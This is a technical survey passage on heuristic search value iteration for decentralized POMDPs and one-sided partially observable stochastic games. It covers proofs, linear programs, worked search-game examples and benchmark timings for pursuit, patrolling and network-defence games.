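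Checking these probabilities for every pair of histories is slow, and different occupancy states group the histories differently, so a vector computed at one is hard to reuse at another. FB-HSVI therefore also looks for a short window of recent actions and observations that determines which group a history belongs to. It starts with a window of zero steps and lengthens it until merging all histories with the same window changes none of the probabilities. In the experiments, a window of one step was enough for the Recycling Robot problem, three for the tiger problem and four for a small grid.

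*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) argues that finite windows give worse policies when important information lies further back. This is true of windows fixed in advance, but FB-HSVI lengthens its window until nothing is lost, up to the full history if necessary. Its running time therefore remains exponential in the worst case.

A user could also accept some loss from merging, which Dibangoye and colleagues prove is at most $T\cdot D\cdot\Delta r$, where $T$ is the horizon, $D$ is the total probability that merging moves to the wrong place, summed over all steps, and $\Delta r$ is the range of the rewards. The bound is loose. If merging misplaced 0.001 of the probability at each of ten steps in the tiger problem, the bound would be 12.1, while the optimal value is 15.2.

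### Recycling Robot and the broadcast channel

In the Recycling Robot problem, two robots collect cans, and each sees only whether its own battery is high or low. A robot can look for a small can, go for a large one that takes both robots to lift, or recharge. The four states are the possible combinations of the robots' battery levels. Dibangoye and colleagues timed three versions of FB-HSVI on this and other problems. The first tries every joint rule, the second uses the constraint solver, and the third also merges histories.

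| Problem | Horizon | All rules | Constraint solver | Solver and merging | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 4 | 9,164 s | 2.66 s | 1.36 s | 4.80 |
| Recycling Robot | 30 | 62.8 s | 37.9 s | 1.13 s | 93.40 |
| Recycling Robot | 100 | did not finish | 259 s | 2.93 s | 308.78 |
| Mars rovers (256 states) | 10 | did not finish | 316 s | 62.7 s | 26.31 |

The constraint solver accounts for most of the gain on the tiger problem, and merging accounts for most of it on Recycling Robot, where a robot needs to know only its latest action and battery reading. On Recycling Robot at horizon 5, FB-HSVI took 0.34 seconds, an improved descendant of MAA* took 72, and an improved version of backward dynamic programming took 1,812. The solvers ran on different computers, but Dibangoye and colleagues expect that to change the times only by a small constant factor.

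On the broadcast channel, often called MABC, FB-HSVI reached 9.29 at horizon 10 and 90.76 at horizon 100. The fixed schedule described earlier earns nearly as much, 90.29 at horizon 100.

### Fixing one player's rule at a time

The planner can also find the best joint rule by choosing player 1's rule first and then player 2's, as long as it accounts for how each choice affects the next. The players still act simultaneously. Peralez, Delage and colleagues first used this idea in *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024), for teams with a chain of command in which each player sees everything that the player below it sees and does. One example is a line of automated vehicles in which each passes all its data to the one behind.

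The planner orders the players from least to most informed, so each player knows the histories and actions of everyone before it. The planner can therefore choose the best action for each of a player's histories separately, working backwards from the most informed player as in a game with perfect information. The computation needed for a backup is proportional to the number of these combinations of histories and actions instead of the number of joint decision rules.

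With four recycling robots and a horizon of 30, the new backup took 0.19 seconds, compared with 836 seconds for a mixed-integer program. A point-based solver using the new backup handled eight robots and ten transmitters, at about 140 seconds per backup. The mixed-integer version ran out of time with five transmitters. The players in these tests shared information up a hierarchy, which made the problems easier than the original ones.

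Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, extended the method to teams whose members share no information. The planner keeps an intermediate occupancy state that includes player 1's new action but not player 2's. Each vector stored at that point is computed for a fixed player 2 rule and a fixed plan for all later steps, so player 1's choices for different histories no longer interact.

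Suppose a vector in the tiger problem is based on player 2 opening the door away from the growl it hears. If player 1 has heard the tiger on the left, listening is worth −7.5, opening the right door −12.2 and opening the left door −78.3, so the planner picks listening. Repeating the calculation for a growl on the right completes the rule after six evaluations, while there are 81 joint rules. With seven recycling robots that have each made one observation, there are almost 4.8 million joint rules, but the planner needs only 42 evaluations per stored vector.

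One backup now takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of stored vectors. The team problem is as hard as before, but the difficulty now lies in the number of steps and vectors the planner needs. A planner that adjusts one player at a time can also get stuck, as happens with the two rescuers. To escape, the algorithm of Peralez and colleagues sometimes accepts a worse policy, and does so less often as the run goes on.

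oSARSA applies this idea in a learning algorithm that keeps one linear function per time step. Each run had one hour on one processor core, and the reported results are the best of three runs. At horizon 100, oSARSA matched FB-HSVI on Recycling Robot (308.79 against 308.78) and on MABC (90.76 for both). On Box Pushing, where two robots move boxes together, it reached a value of 941 at horizon 40, against 636 for FB-HSVI, which clearly hadn't closed the gap between its bounds. Even at horizon 10, where the 2013 experiments gave 220.45 as optimal to within 0.01, oSARSA found 224.26, so either the earlier result missed its tolerance or the two tests used slightly different versions of the problem.

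The sequential solver also planned for seven recycling robots over ten steps, while the version that chose all rules at once ran out of time with seven robots over two steps. But the sequential solver converges to an ε-optimal policy only in the limit, and because it keeps no upper bound, a user who stops it cannot tell how much better another policy might be. FB-HSVI has an upper bound, but the bound consists of points instead of vectors, so FB-HSVI cannot take full advantage of the faster backups.

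### Why a team can publish its rules

The planner chooses each rule knowing all the earlier ones, as if the players announced their rules to each other. This is harmless in a team because the players agree on the rules in advance, and knowing a teammate's rule doesn't reveal what that teammate has seen. A player who knows that its teammate will open the door away from the growl still doesn't know on which side the teammate heard it. Players also have no reason to depart from the plan, since doing so would lower their own reward.

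Opponents in a zero-sum game don't tell each other their rules, so in hidden matching pennies "always heads" is an unsafe reply for player 2 to a probability of 2/5. Player 1 can switch to heads unnoticed, whereas if it had to announce its rule, player 2 could see the change and respond. Delage and colleagues call such a reply locally but not globally consistent, because it solves the second step for the given occupancy state but may not belong to any equilibrium of the whole game. Escudie and colleagues, who adapt sequential planning to zero-sum games, therefore use one summary of the past to compute values and another to extract strategies.

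## Heuristic search when one player sees everything

If one player sees everything, there is only one belief to reason about, which removes the nested beliefs that make games between two opponents hard to solve. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) used this to plan for pursuers who can't see the evader. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček extended HSVI to all discounted zero-sum games of this type in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2017). The 2020 paper by Horák and colleagues, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, gives the full proofs, a way to extract strategies and new experiments.

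### An opponent who sees everything

In a one-sided POSG, player 1 tries to maximise the total discounted reward and player 2 tries to minimise it. At the start of each step player 2 sees the current state, then both players choose their actions simultaneously. Afterwards player 2 learns player 1's action and observation. Player 1 learns only its own observation and doesn't see its reward.

Player 2 therefore always knows player 1's complete history and belief, so there is no chain of beliefs about beliefs. Only the action player 1 is about to take is hidden from player 2.

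The assumption suits security problems, where player 1 is a defender who can't tell how much an attacker has found out. The value of a defender's strategy is its expected total against the worst possible attacker. An attacker who sees less can follow only some of the strategies open to one who sees everything, so it can't push the defender's expected total any lower. Solving the one-sided game therefore gives the defender a guarantee that holds however much the attacker knows. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) uses the same worst-case definition for planning with an uncertain model.

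The guarantee can be pessimistic against an opponent who doesn't see everything. Suppose a jewel is hidden at random in one of two rooms. A guard who doesn't know where it is tosses a coin to pick a room to watch, and a thief enters one room. A thief who sees everything goes straight to the jewel and gets it whenever the guard is in the other room, which is half the time. A thief who doesn't know where the jewel is gets it only a quarter of the time. The guard's guarantee of losing the jewel at most half the time holds against both.

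### A search game with two rooms

This small game has all the features that matter for the solver. A hider, player 2, is in one of two rooms. At each step a searcher, player 1, picks a room to search, and the hider chooses which room to be in at the next step. The searcher earns 1 if the hider was in the searched room and 0 otherwise, but gets no feedback during play. The discount factor is 0.9.

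Let $b$ be the searcher's probability that the hider is in the left room. Searching the likelier room earns $\max(b,1-b)$ on average in the first step. From the second step on, the searcher can earn 0.5 per step by searching at random, and the hider can prevent anything more by being equally likely to be in either room. Those later steps are worth $0.9\cdot0.5/(1-0.9)=4.5$, so

$$V^*(b)=\max(b,\,1-b)+4.5.$$

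The game is worth 5 at a belief of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.8 and 5.5 when the searcher knows where the hider is.

### Why the value function is convex

Against any fixed strategy of player 1, player 2 can choose its best reply separately for each starting state, because it sees the state before it acts. Let $\alpha(s)$ be what player 1 gets against that reply when play starts in state $s$. If player 1 starts with belief $b$, its worst-case total is $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$, which is linear in $b$. Every strategy of player 1 therefore has an α-vector, just as a one-player plan does. In the search game, the strategy "search left now, then search at random" has the vector (5.5, 4.5), where the first number is for a hider who starts on the left.

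Player 1 can choose the best strategy for its belief, so the value function is the highest of these lines and is convex. This requires player 2 to know the starting state. Otherwise, player 2 would have to choose one reply for all states at once, and player 1's worst case for a given strategy would be the lowest of several lines, a concave curve that no α-vector can represent.

### The stage game

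A backup for one player compares the player's actions. A backup for a one-sided game has to solve a small game instead, which Horák and colleagues call the stage game. Player 1 chooses a probability $\pi_1(a_1)$ for each of its actions, and player 2 chooses a probability $\pi_2(a_2\mid s)$ for each of its actions in each state. If player 1 then plays $a_1$ and observes $z$, its next belief is

$$b^{a_1,\pi_2,z}(s')=\frac{\sum_{s,a_2}b(s)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,P(s',z\mid s,a_1,a_2)}{\Pr(z\mid b,a_1,\pi_2)}.$$

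Unlike in a POMDP, the next belief depends on $\pi_2$, which player 1 doesn't see. Given an estimate $V$ of the value of the rest of the game, the payoff of the stage game is

$$u_V(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a_1,a_2)\big]+\gamma\sum_{a_1,z}\Pr(a_1,z)\;V\big(b^{a_1,\pi_2,z}\big).$$

This payoff is linear in $\pi_1$ and, because $V$ is convex, convex in $\pi_2$, so the stage game has a value by the minimax theorem. The backup returns this value, written $[HV](b)$.

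When $V$ is the maximum of a finite set of vectors $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$, a linear program computes it:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad&\sum_s b(s)\,v(s)\\ \text{subject to}\quad& v(s)\le\sum_{a_1}\Big[\pi_1(a_1)\,r(s,a_1,a_2)+\gamma\sum_{z,s'}P(s',z\mid s,a_1,a_2)\sum_i\lambda_i^{a_1,z}\alpha_i(s')\Big]\quad\text{for every }s\text{ and }a_2,\\ &\sum_i\lambda_i^{a_1,z}=\pi_1(a_1)\quad\text{for every }a_1\text{ and }z,\\ &\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)=1,\qquad \lambda_i^{a_1,z}\ge0,\ \pi_1(a_1)\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

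The first constraint limits $v(s)$ to what player 1 gets when player 2 picks the action worst for player 1 in state $s$. $\lambda_i^{a_1,z}$ is the probability that player 1 plays $a_1$ and would continue with the strategy corresponding to $\alpha_i$ after observing $z$. Using this joint probability keeps the program linear because it avoids multiplying two unknowns, the probability of the action and the vector that follows it. The resulting values $v(s)$ form the new α-vector.

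Suppose the solver has the vectors (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5) for the search game and backs up the belief 0.8. The searcher should search left now, which earns 0.8 on average. If it then continued with the strategy behind (5.5, 4.5), the hider would go right, and the total would be only $0.8+0.9\cdot4.5=4.85$. The linear program instead gives each vector a weight of one half. This mixture is worth 5 wherever the hider goes, so the total is $0.8+0.9\cdot5=5.3$ and the new vector is (5.5, 4.5). A one-player backup never needs such a mixture, because no opponent chooses the next state to hurt the player.

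The solution to the dual of this linear program is player 2's best stage strategy. The solver uses a modified version of the dual to back up its upper bound, which it stores as points instead of vectors.

### Why repeated backups converge

Suppose two estimates $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $C$ at every belief. For any pair of stage strategies, the immediate rewards in the two stage games are identical, and the later values enter with probabilities that sum to 1 and a factor of $\gamma$. The payoffs therefore differ by at most $\gamma C$. If every payoff in a game changes by at most $\gamma C$, so does the amount that a player can guarantee, which gives

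$$\max_b\big|[HV](b)-[HW](b)\big|\le\gamma\,\max_b\big|V(b)-W(b)\big|.$$

A backup leaves the optimal value function $V^*$ unchanged, because any strategy for player 1 consists of a first stage strategy and a strategy for each action and observation that can follow. Each round of backups at all beliefs therefore multiplies an estimate's largest error by at most $\gamma$, whatever convex function the solver started from. In the search game, an error of 10 falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds.

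The belief appears only in the objective of the linear program, so the set of feasible solutions is the same for every belief. This set has finitely many corners, and at least one of them is optimal for any given belief. A round of exact value iteration could therefore list all the corners and turn each into a vector. But there can be a huge number of corners, and Horák and colleagues don't expect this to work beyond very small games, so they turned to HSVI.

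### A trial in the one-sided game

The solver keeps a set of vectors for the lower bound and a set of points for the upper bound, as HSVI does for one player. The first vector is the worst-case value of always choosing actions uniformly at random. The first points come from the version of the game in which player 1 also sees everything. In the search game, these give a lower bound of 5 and an upper bound of 10 at every belief.

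At each belief along a trial, the solver solves two stage games, one with each bound in place of $V$. It uses the two solutions to add a vector to the lower bound and a point to the upper bound. To choose the next belief, it takes player 1's strategy $\pi_1$ from the game with the upper bound and player 2's strategy $\pi_2$ from the game with the lower bound, so each player acts on the bound more favourable to it.

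This choice of strategies gives the same kind of inequality as in the one-player case. In the game with the upper bound, player 2 might have a better reply to $\pi_1$ than $\pi_2$, so $[H\bar V](b)\le u_{\bar V}(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. In the game with the lower bound, player 1 might have a better reply to $\pi_2$ than $\pi_1$, so $[H\underline V](b)\ge u_{\underline V}(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the immediate rewards and leaves

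$$[H\bar V](b)-[H\underline V](b)\;\le\;\gamma\sum_{a_1,z}\Pr(a_1,z)\,\text{gap}\big(b^{a_1,\pi_2,z}\big).$$

The trial moves to the action and observation with the largest probability-weighted excess gap. It stops when no belief that can follow has a positive excess gap, and the solver then backs up the same beliefs again in reverse order.

### Why the one-player termination proof fails

The single-agent proof works by counting histories. Each history determines a single belief, so once the gap after a history is small enough, the solver never has to return to it. In a one-sided game, however, the same history can lead to different beliefs.

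Suppose the searcher believes with probability 0.8 that the hider is on the left. If the hider leaves the left room with probability $q_L$ and the right room with probability $q_R$, the searcher's next belief is $0.8(1-q_L)+0.2\,q_R$, whichever room it searched.

| What the hider does | Searcher's next belief in the left room |
|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0 |
| Always switches rooms | 0.2 |
| Leaves the left room with probability 3/8, never leaves the right | 0.5 |
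| Always stays put | 0.8 |
| Always goes left | 1 |

The searcher sees the same thing in every row, and other probabilities give every belief in between. The one-player proof works because a belief has only finitely many successors. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) points out that here a belief has uncountably many, one for each way player 2 can randomise.

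The solver's estimate of what the hider will do also changes during the run. At the start the lower bound is 5 everywhere, so every row of the table is equally good for the hider, and the linear program may return any of them. A backup at 0.8 then adds the vector (5.5, 4.5), which makes beliefs above 0.5 worse for the hider. The next trial can therefore take the same action, get the same observation and reach a different belief. In 2017, Horák and colleagues warned that player 2 may always be able to avoid a belief with a small gap by moving to another belief arbitrarily close to it. One trial might close the gap at 0.5, the next at 0.501 and the next at 0.5001, with infinitely many beliefs still left.

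### Closing a ball of beliefs at once

The repair is to make each trial finish a whole neighbourhood of beliefs. This is possible because the value can't change much between nearby beliefs. Let $L=r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ and $U=r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ be the lowest and highest possible totals, and measure the distance between two beliefs by the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. All entries of an α-vector lie between $L$ and $U$, so its value changes by at most

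$$\delta=\frac{U-L}{2}$$

per unit of distance. The same limit applies to a maximum of such vectors, and therefore to the lower bound and to $V^*$.

The upper bound may be steeper, because its stored points can have very different values and lie close together. The solver therefore replaces the interpolated bound $\bar V_{\text{hull}}$ by

$$\bar V(b)=\min_{b'}\Big[\bar V_{\text{hull}}(b')+\delta\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1\Big],$$

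which it can compute with a linear program. The result is still an upper bound, since $V^*$ can't rise faster than $\delta$ per unit of distance either. Both bounds now obey the limit, so the gap between them changes by at most $2\delta$ per unit of distance.

One-player HSVI accepts a gap of $\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$ at depth $t$. The solver for one-sided games uses a stricter threshold,

$$\rho(0)=\varepsilon,\qquad \rho(t+1)=\frac{\rho(t)-2\delta D}{\gamma},$$

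where $D$ is a small radius. Suppose a trial stops at a belief $b$ at depth $t$ because the gap at every belief that can follow is at most $\rho(t+1)$. The backup then reduces the gap at $b$ to at most $\gamma\rho(t+1)=\rho(t)-2\delta D$. This is $2\delta D$ smaller than it needs to be, and the gap can grow by at most $2\delta D$ within a distance of $D$. Every belief in a ball of radius $D$ around $b$ is therefore within the threshold too.

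No later trial will visit a belief in that ball at the same depth. The beliefs at which trials stop at any one depth are therefore all more than $D$ apart, and only finitely many such beliefs exist. The number of depths is also finite, provided that

$$D<\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}{2\delta},$$

because the threshold then keeps growing until it exceeds $U-L$, the largest possible gap. The solver must therefore stop, and it can stop only with a gap of at most ε at the starting belief. Without discounting the threshold would not grow, and *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* handles that case by solving a series of depth-limited games.

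In the search game, $L=0$, $U=10$ and $\delta=5$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the radius must be below 0.01. If we choose $D=0.005$, the threshold at depth $t$ is $0.5+0.5\cdot0.9^{-t}$, so the longest possible trial has 28 steps, compared with 22 under the one-player threshold. At most 400 beliefs between 0 and 1 can all be more than 0.005 apart. The proof therefore gives a bound of 11,200 trials.

The solver needs far less work than the worst-case limit if it backs up the right beliefs. Each backup at 0.5 reduces the gap there by a tenth, so 15 backups at 0.5 and one at 0.8 bring the gap at 0.8 from 5 to 0.93. This limit is much higher in larger games because the number of balls that fit grows exponentially with the number of states.

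The 2017 version of the proof used the Euclidean distance between beliefs and a constant of $U-L$, which is too small for games with more than four states. For example, a game could have 100 states that never change, with a reward of always 1 in half of them and 0 in the other half. A belief spread evenly over the first half and one spread evenly over the second differ in value by $U-L$, but the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.2. An upper bound corrected with this constant could therefore fall below the true value. The later version uses the sum of absolute differences, which avoids the problem for any number of states.

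### Turning the bounds into strategies

A small gap shows what the game is worth, but the players still need strategies that achieve it.

Player 2's strategy is simpler. At each step it solves the stage game at player 1's current belief, using the final upper bound, and draws an action for the state it sees. It then observes player 1's action and observation and updates player 1's belief, which it can do exactly because it knows its own stage strategy. Horák and colleagues prove that a backup never raises the final upper bound at any belief, so player 2 can hold player 1 to at most the upper bound at the starting belief, however player 1 plays. In the search game, if the searcher's belief starts at 0.8, the hider would leave the left room with probability 3/8 and could then stay where it is forever, since the searcher gets no feedback.

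The same method fails for player 1, for the reason that made "always heads" unsafe in hidden matching pennies. When the searcher's belief is 0.5, "always search left" solves the stage game, but a hider who expects this will stay in the right room and lose nothing.

Player 1 therefore also keeps a vector of minimum totals, with one entry per state. Horák and colleagues call this vector a gadget and adapted the idea from continual resolving, which the poker program DeepStack uses to recompute its strategy during a hand.

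1. Player 1 starts with the α-vector that is best at its starting belief.
2. It solves the linear program for the stage game with one more set of constraints, which require $v(s)$ to be at least the current minimum in every state $s$.
3. It draws an action $a_1$ from the solution and observes $z$.
4. The solution says which mixture of α-vectors to continue with after $a_1$ and $z$, and this mixture becomes the new vector of minimums. Player 1 updates its belief and returns to step 2.

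The searcher at belief 0.8 starts with minimums (5.5, 4.5). To get 5.5 when the hider is on the left, it has to search left now, which earns 1, and continue with a strategy worth $4.5/0.9=5$ wherever the hider goes, so its new minimums are (5, 5). Let $x$ be the probability that it searches left in the second step. No strategy guarantees more than 5 from the third step on against a hider who can go to either room, so the searcher can get at most $x+4.5$ if the hider is on the left and $(1-x)+4.5$ if it is on the right. Both must be at least 5, so the searcher has to search each room with probability $1/2$. The new minimums rule out always searching left, which would earn at most 4.5 if the hider is on the right.

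Player 1 now uses the belief only to choose among strategies that all meet the minimums, so the guarantee holds even if the belief is wrong. The linear program always has a solution because the solver built each vector from a stage strategy and earlier vectors. The first vector comes from choosing at random forever, so it can be its own continuation. Player 1 is therefore guaranteed at least the lower bound at the starting belief.

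If the solver stops with a gap of at most ε, the two strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy. Each strategy is also ε-optimal. If the user interrupts the run, both guarantees hold with the current gap in place of ε. Each player has to solve a linear program at every step of play, because the solver never writes out the complete strategies.

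### Pursuit, search and patrolling

Horák and colleagues tested the solver on three types of security game in 2017 and again in 2020 with an improved implementation. They scaled the rewards to a range of 100 and ran the solver until the gap at the starting belief was at most 1.

In the pursuit-evasion games, two pursuers under central control chase an evader on a grid with three rows. They know their own positions but can't see the evader, and they receive 100 for a capture. In the search games, an attacker tries to cross a graph through two checkpoint zones without meeting any of the defender's units, each of which patrols one zone. The attacker leaves traces that the defender can detect, but can remove them by waiting for one step. If the attacker gets across, the defender loses 100.

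| Game | States | Transitions | Time in 2017 | Time in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit on a 3 × 3 grid | 143 | 2,671 | 9 s | 4.5 s |
| Search with one unit in each zone | 964 | 9,633 | 3.5 hours | 640 s |
| Search with two units in the first zone and one in the second | 4,656 | 121,239 | 27 minutes | 560 s |

Both search games have five nodes in each zone, but the smaller one took longer to solve in both years. Horák and colleagues explain that a single unit in the first zone makes the defender's coordination problem harder, so the number of states is a poor guide to running time.

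Solving time for the pursuit games grew exponentially with grid width. In 2017, a 3 × 6 grid with 1,299 states took 3.5 hours. In 2020, the solver finished a 3 × 7 grid in just under three hours, but on a 3 × 8 grid with 3,171 states and 92,531 transitions, it still had a gap of 1.245 at the ten-hour limit.

In the patrolling games, a patroller moves around a random graph while an attacker watches and chooses where and when to strike. The patroller doesn't know whether an attack has begun and has three or four steps to reach the place under attack. These games have at most 856 states and 6,409 transitions. With three steps, the 2020 version solved even the largest graphs, which have 17 vertices, in about five minutes or less on average. With four steps, it solved only 70% of the graphs of that size within ten hours, and the average gap on the rest was 3.77. In 2017, the hardest four-step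 games had 13 vertices, and Horák and colleagues solved 60% of them. On three-step games, their general solver was mostly faster than the published times for an algorithm designed for patrolling.

Some of the improvement between the two versions may come from a faster computer. The later version also had up to 20 minutes to compute its initial bounds, compared with 20 seconds for the first. Horák and colleagues found that tighter initial bounds made the solver about ten times faster on the pursuit games. The initial bounds affect the whole run because the solver uses them to choose which beliefs to visit.

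The later solver also uses what player 1 knows. The pursuers know their own positions, so their belief only has to cover the cells where the evader might be. On a 3 × 8 grid, that takes at most 24 numbers instead of 3,171, which makes the linear programs smaller.

Even so, the linear programs took up most of the time. Backing up the upper bound usually took 30–50% of the running time, and 60.5% on the 3 × 7 pursuit grid. Backing up the lower bound took 10–20% in most games. Removing vectors and points that no longer affect the bounds took another 10–20%, but over 40% in the patrolling games with four steps. All three operations take longer as the number of stored vectors and points grows, and the linear programs also grow with the number of states. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) reduces the size of the beliefs for larger games, but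 loses the guarantees.

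## Extensions of the one-sided solver

The basic one-sided solver requires that the opponent sees everything, that the discount factor is below 1, and that there are few enough states for every belief to list a probability for each one. Researchers have relaxed each of these requirements, though some of the extensions lose part of the guarantee.

### Private information on both sides

Assuming that the opponent sees everything is safe, but it can produce bad advice. Horák's *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability* gives the example of a poker variant in which one player can pay the other to reveal their cards. A one-sided model assumes that the payer already knows the cards, so it recommends that the other player take the money and show them.

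In 2019, Horák and Bošanský extended HSVI to a class of games in which both players have private information. The state has two parts, and each player sees only their own part. After every step, both players see the same two observations, one about each player. The observation about player 2 depends only on player 2's state and action. Player 2's next state depends on that state and action and on the public observations, but not on player 1's private information. The same rules apply to player 1 with the roles reversed, and the two starting states are independent.

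These conditions prevent nested beliefs. Player 1's new belief depends on its old belief, on how player 2 acts in each state, and on the public observations. Player 2 knows all three, so it can calculate player 1's belief exactly, and player 1 can do the same for player 2. Poker with a single deck does not meet the conditions, because a player who holds an ace knows that the opponent is less likely to have one. Liar's dice meets them, since each player rolls their own dice in secret and bids in public.

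A two-sided version of the earlier search game shows what happens to the value function. Each player hides a token in the left or right room. At each step, both guess where the other's token is and choose where to put their own next. Player 1 earns 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 when player 2 guesses correctly, and neither gets any feedback. Let $b_1$ be player 1's probability that player 2's token is on the left, and $b_2$ player 2's probability that player 1's token is. Both should guess the likelier room now. From the next step on, each can hide and guess at random, so the later steps cancel out:

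$$V^*(b_1,b_2)=\max(b_1,1-b_1)-\max(b_2,1-b_2).$$

This function is convex in $b_1$ and concave in $b_2$, and Horák proves the same for every game in the class. A strategy of player 1 still has a value that is linear in $b_1$, but only for a fixed $b_2$, because player 2's best reply depends on what it believes. An α-vector therefore isn't enough on its own. The solver stores each vector $\alpha_i$ with the opponent's belief $\beta_i$ at which it is valid, and computes the lower bound as

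$$\underline V(b_1,b_2)=\max_{\lambda}\Big[\sum_i\lambda_i\,\alpha_i(b_1)-\delta\,\Big\lVert b_2-\sum_i\lambda_i\beta_i\Big\rVert_1\Big],$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Mixing the stored beliefs is safe because $V^*$ is concave in $b_2$. The last term covers any remaining distance to $b_2$, using the same limit $\delta=(U-L)/2$ on how fast the value can change as in the one-sided solver. The upper bound is the mirror image.

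In the token game, suppose player 1 guesses left and then plays at random. This strategy is worth $b_1-0.5$ if player 2's belief is 0.5 and $b_1-0.9$ if it is 0.9. For a belief of 0.7, the solver can mix the two vectors equally and get $b_1-0.7$, which is the true value when $b_1=0.8$. For a belief of 1, it has to take the vector at 0.9 and subtract a correction, δ times the distance between the two beliefs. The distance is 0.2, and δ is 10 when the discount factor is 0.9, so the bound at $b_1=0.8$ is −2.1, while the true value is −0.2. The solver therefore needs vectors that cover the relevant beliefs of both players.

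Each backup still solves a stage game and shrinks errors by the discount factor. The solver is still guaranteed to approximate the value at the starting beliefs to within ε.

### Playing until a target, without a discount

*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* (Tomášek, Horák et al., 2021) removes the discount. Player 1 incurs a positive cost at every step until play reaches a target state, and player 2 tries to maximize the total. The paper assumes that player 1 could reach the target at a finite expected cost by acting at random, whatever player 2 does. This is the two-player version of the problem that Goal-HSVI solves.

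The one-sided solver relies on the discount to shrink errors at each backup and to raise the threshold that ends a trial. Tomášek and colleagues replace it with a series of games in which player 1 chooses freely for $k$ steps and must then act at random until the end. Player 1 could follow the same plan in the full game, so the optimal cost $C_k$ of the restricted game is never below the true optimal cost $C^*$. Let $W$ be the highest expected cost of random play from any belief, $W_0$ its cost from the start, and $c$ the lowest cost of a step. Then

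$$C_k-C^*\le\frac{W_0}{c\,k}\,W.$$

As with Goal-HSVI's depth limit, long plays are rare because they accumulate too much cost. At most a fraction $W_0/(ck)$ of plays last $k$ steps, and being forced to act at random from then on adds at most $W$ to each of these.

Suppose the searcher in the original search game incurs a cost of 1 per search and stops on finding the hider. Random search takes two steps on average, so the bound gives $k=2\cdot2/0.1=40$ for an accuracy of 0.1, although $k=1$ is enough. If the searcher believes the hider is in one room with probability 0.8, it should search that room first and then search at random, for an expected cost of $1+0.2\cdot2=1.4$.

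Because the bound can be this loose, the solver starts with $k=1$ and increases it only as needed. For each $k$ it runs a finite-horizon HSVI in which the tolerated gap falls from ε to zero in equal steps, instead of growing with depth. Trials still end, because the cost of random play after step $k$ is known and the two bounds meet there. Besides the bounds for the restricted game, the solver keeps an optimistic estimate of the cost of the full game, which starts at zero and rises whenever the solver backs up a belief. The solver stops once this estimate is within ε of the cost that player 1 can already guarantee, so the result is within ε of the value of the undiscounted game.

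Tomášek and colleagues tested the solver on a chase with two pursuers and an unseen evader, where every move costs 1 and ε is 1. They compared it with the original solver, which can only approximate the problem by using a discount factor close to 1.

| Solver | 3 × 3 grid | 3 × 4 grid | 3 × 5 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New solver, no discount | 2 s | 54.5 s | 607 s |
| Original, γ = 0.95 | 1 s | 4 s | 7.5 s |
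| Original, γ = 0.99 | 4 s | 133.5 s | 1,385.5 s |
| Original, γ = 0.999 | 58.5 s | 2,032 s | 15,259 s |

The original solver is fast with a discount factor of 0.95, but it then solves a rather different problem. A chase of 20 moves counts as 12.8 moves and a chase that never ends counts as 20, so the pursuers have less reason to finish. On a 3 × 6 grid, neither the new solver nor the original with a discount factor of 0.999 reached the required accuracy in ten hours. Their gaps were 1.47 and 4.96, respectively.

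### Compressed beliefs for network security

*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* uses a one-sided game to model an attacker who breaks into a computer network and moves from machine to machine towards a valuable target. At each step, the defender puts a honeypot, a decoy that detects intruders, on one connection. The attacker picks a path to the target from any machine it already controls and incurs a cost for each connection it crosses. If the path crosses the honeypot, the attacker incurs an extra cost and stops there, and the defender learns of the attack and can move the honeypot. The attacker keeps the machines it has infected. The defender tries to maximize the attacker's total cost.

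The state is the set of infected machines. With 17 machines there are 32,769 possible states, and each additional machine roughly doubles the number. The compressed solver stores only the probability that each machine is infected, which takes 17 numbers. Many beliefs share the same 17 numbers, so each backup lets the attacker choose whichever of those beliefs is worst for the defender.

Suppose machines A and B are each infected with probability 0.5. Reaching the target costs the attacker 1 from an infected machine and 4 from anywhere else. If the machines are either both infected or both clean, the attacker's expected cost is 2.5. If exactly one is infected, the cost is 1. The defender may know from its observations that the machines are infected together, but the compressed belief is the same in both cases, so the solver has to use a cost of 1.

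The attacker's extra choice can only hurt the defender, so the value of the compressed game is never above the true value. The solver's lower bound is therefore still valid for the original game, but the true value may lie above the upper bound. When the two bounds meet, the solver has solved the compressed game, but the gap between them doesn't measure how much value the compression lost, so the solution is no longer guaranteed to be near-optimal for the original game.

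The value function of the compressed game is still convex, so HSVI can run much as before. The stage game's linear program would still list every possible set of infected machines, so the solver rewrites it. The new program uses the probability of each path and, for each path and machine, the probability that the attacker takes that path while the machine is infected. The upper bound also needs a new form, because the infection probabilities of 17 machines form a cube with 131,072 corners. Infecting another machine never raises the attacker's cost, so an upper bound for the case with no infections is valid for every other case, and the solver can store that one point instead of all the corners.

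In tests on random networks, the original solver ran out of memory on half of the 11-machine networks. The compressed solver used less than 1 gigabyte even with 17 machines, but was sometimes slower than the original on small networks. To measure the loss from compression, Horák, Bošanský and colleagues compared the compressed solver's lower bound with the original solver's upper bound on networks of five to ten machines. Across 100 networks of each size, the largest difference was between 0.5% and 1%. The true loss was probably smaller, because this difference includes the gap between the original solver's own bounds.

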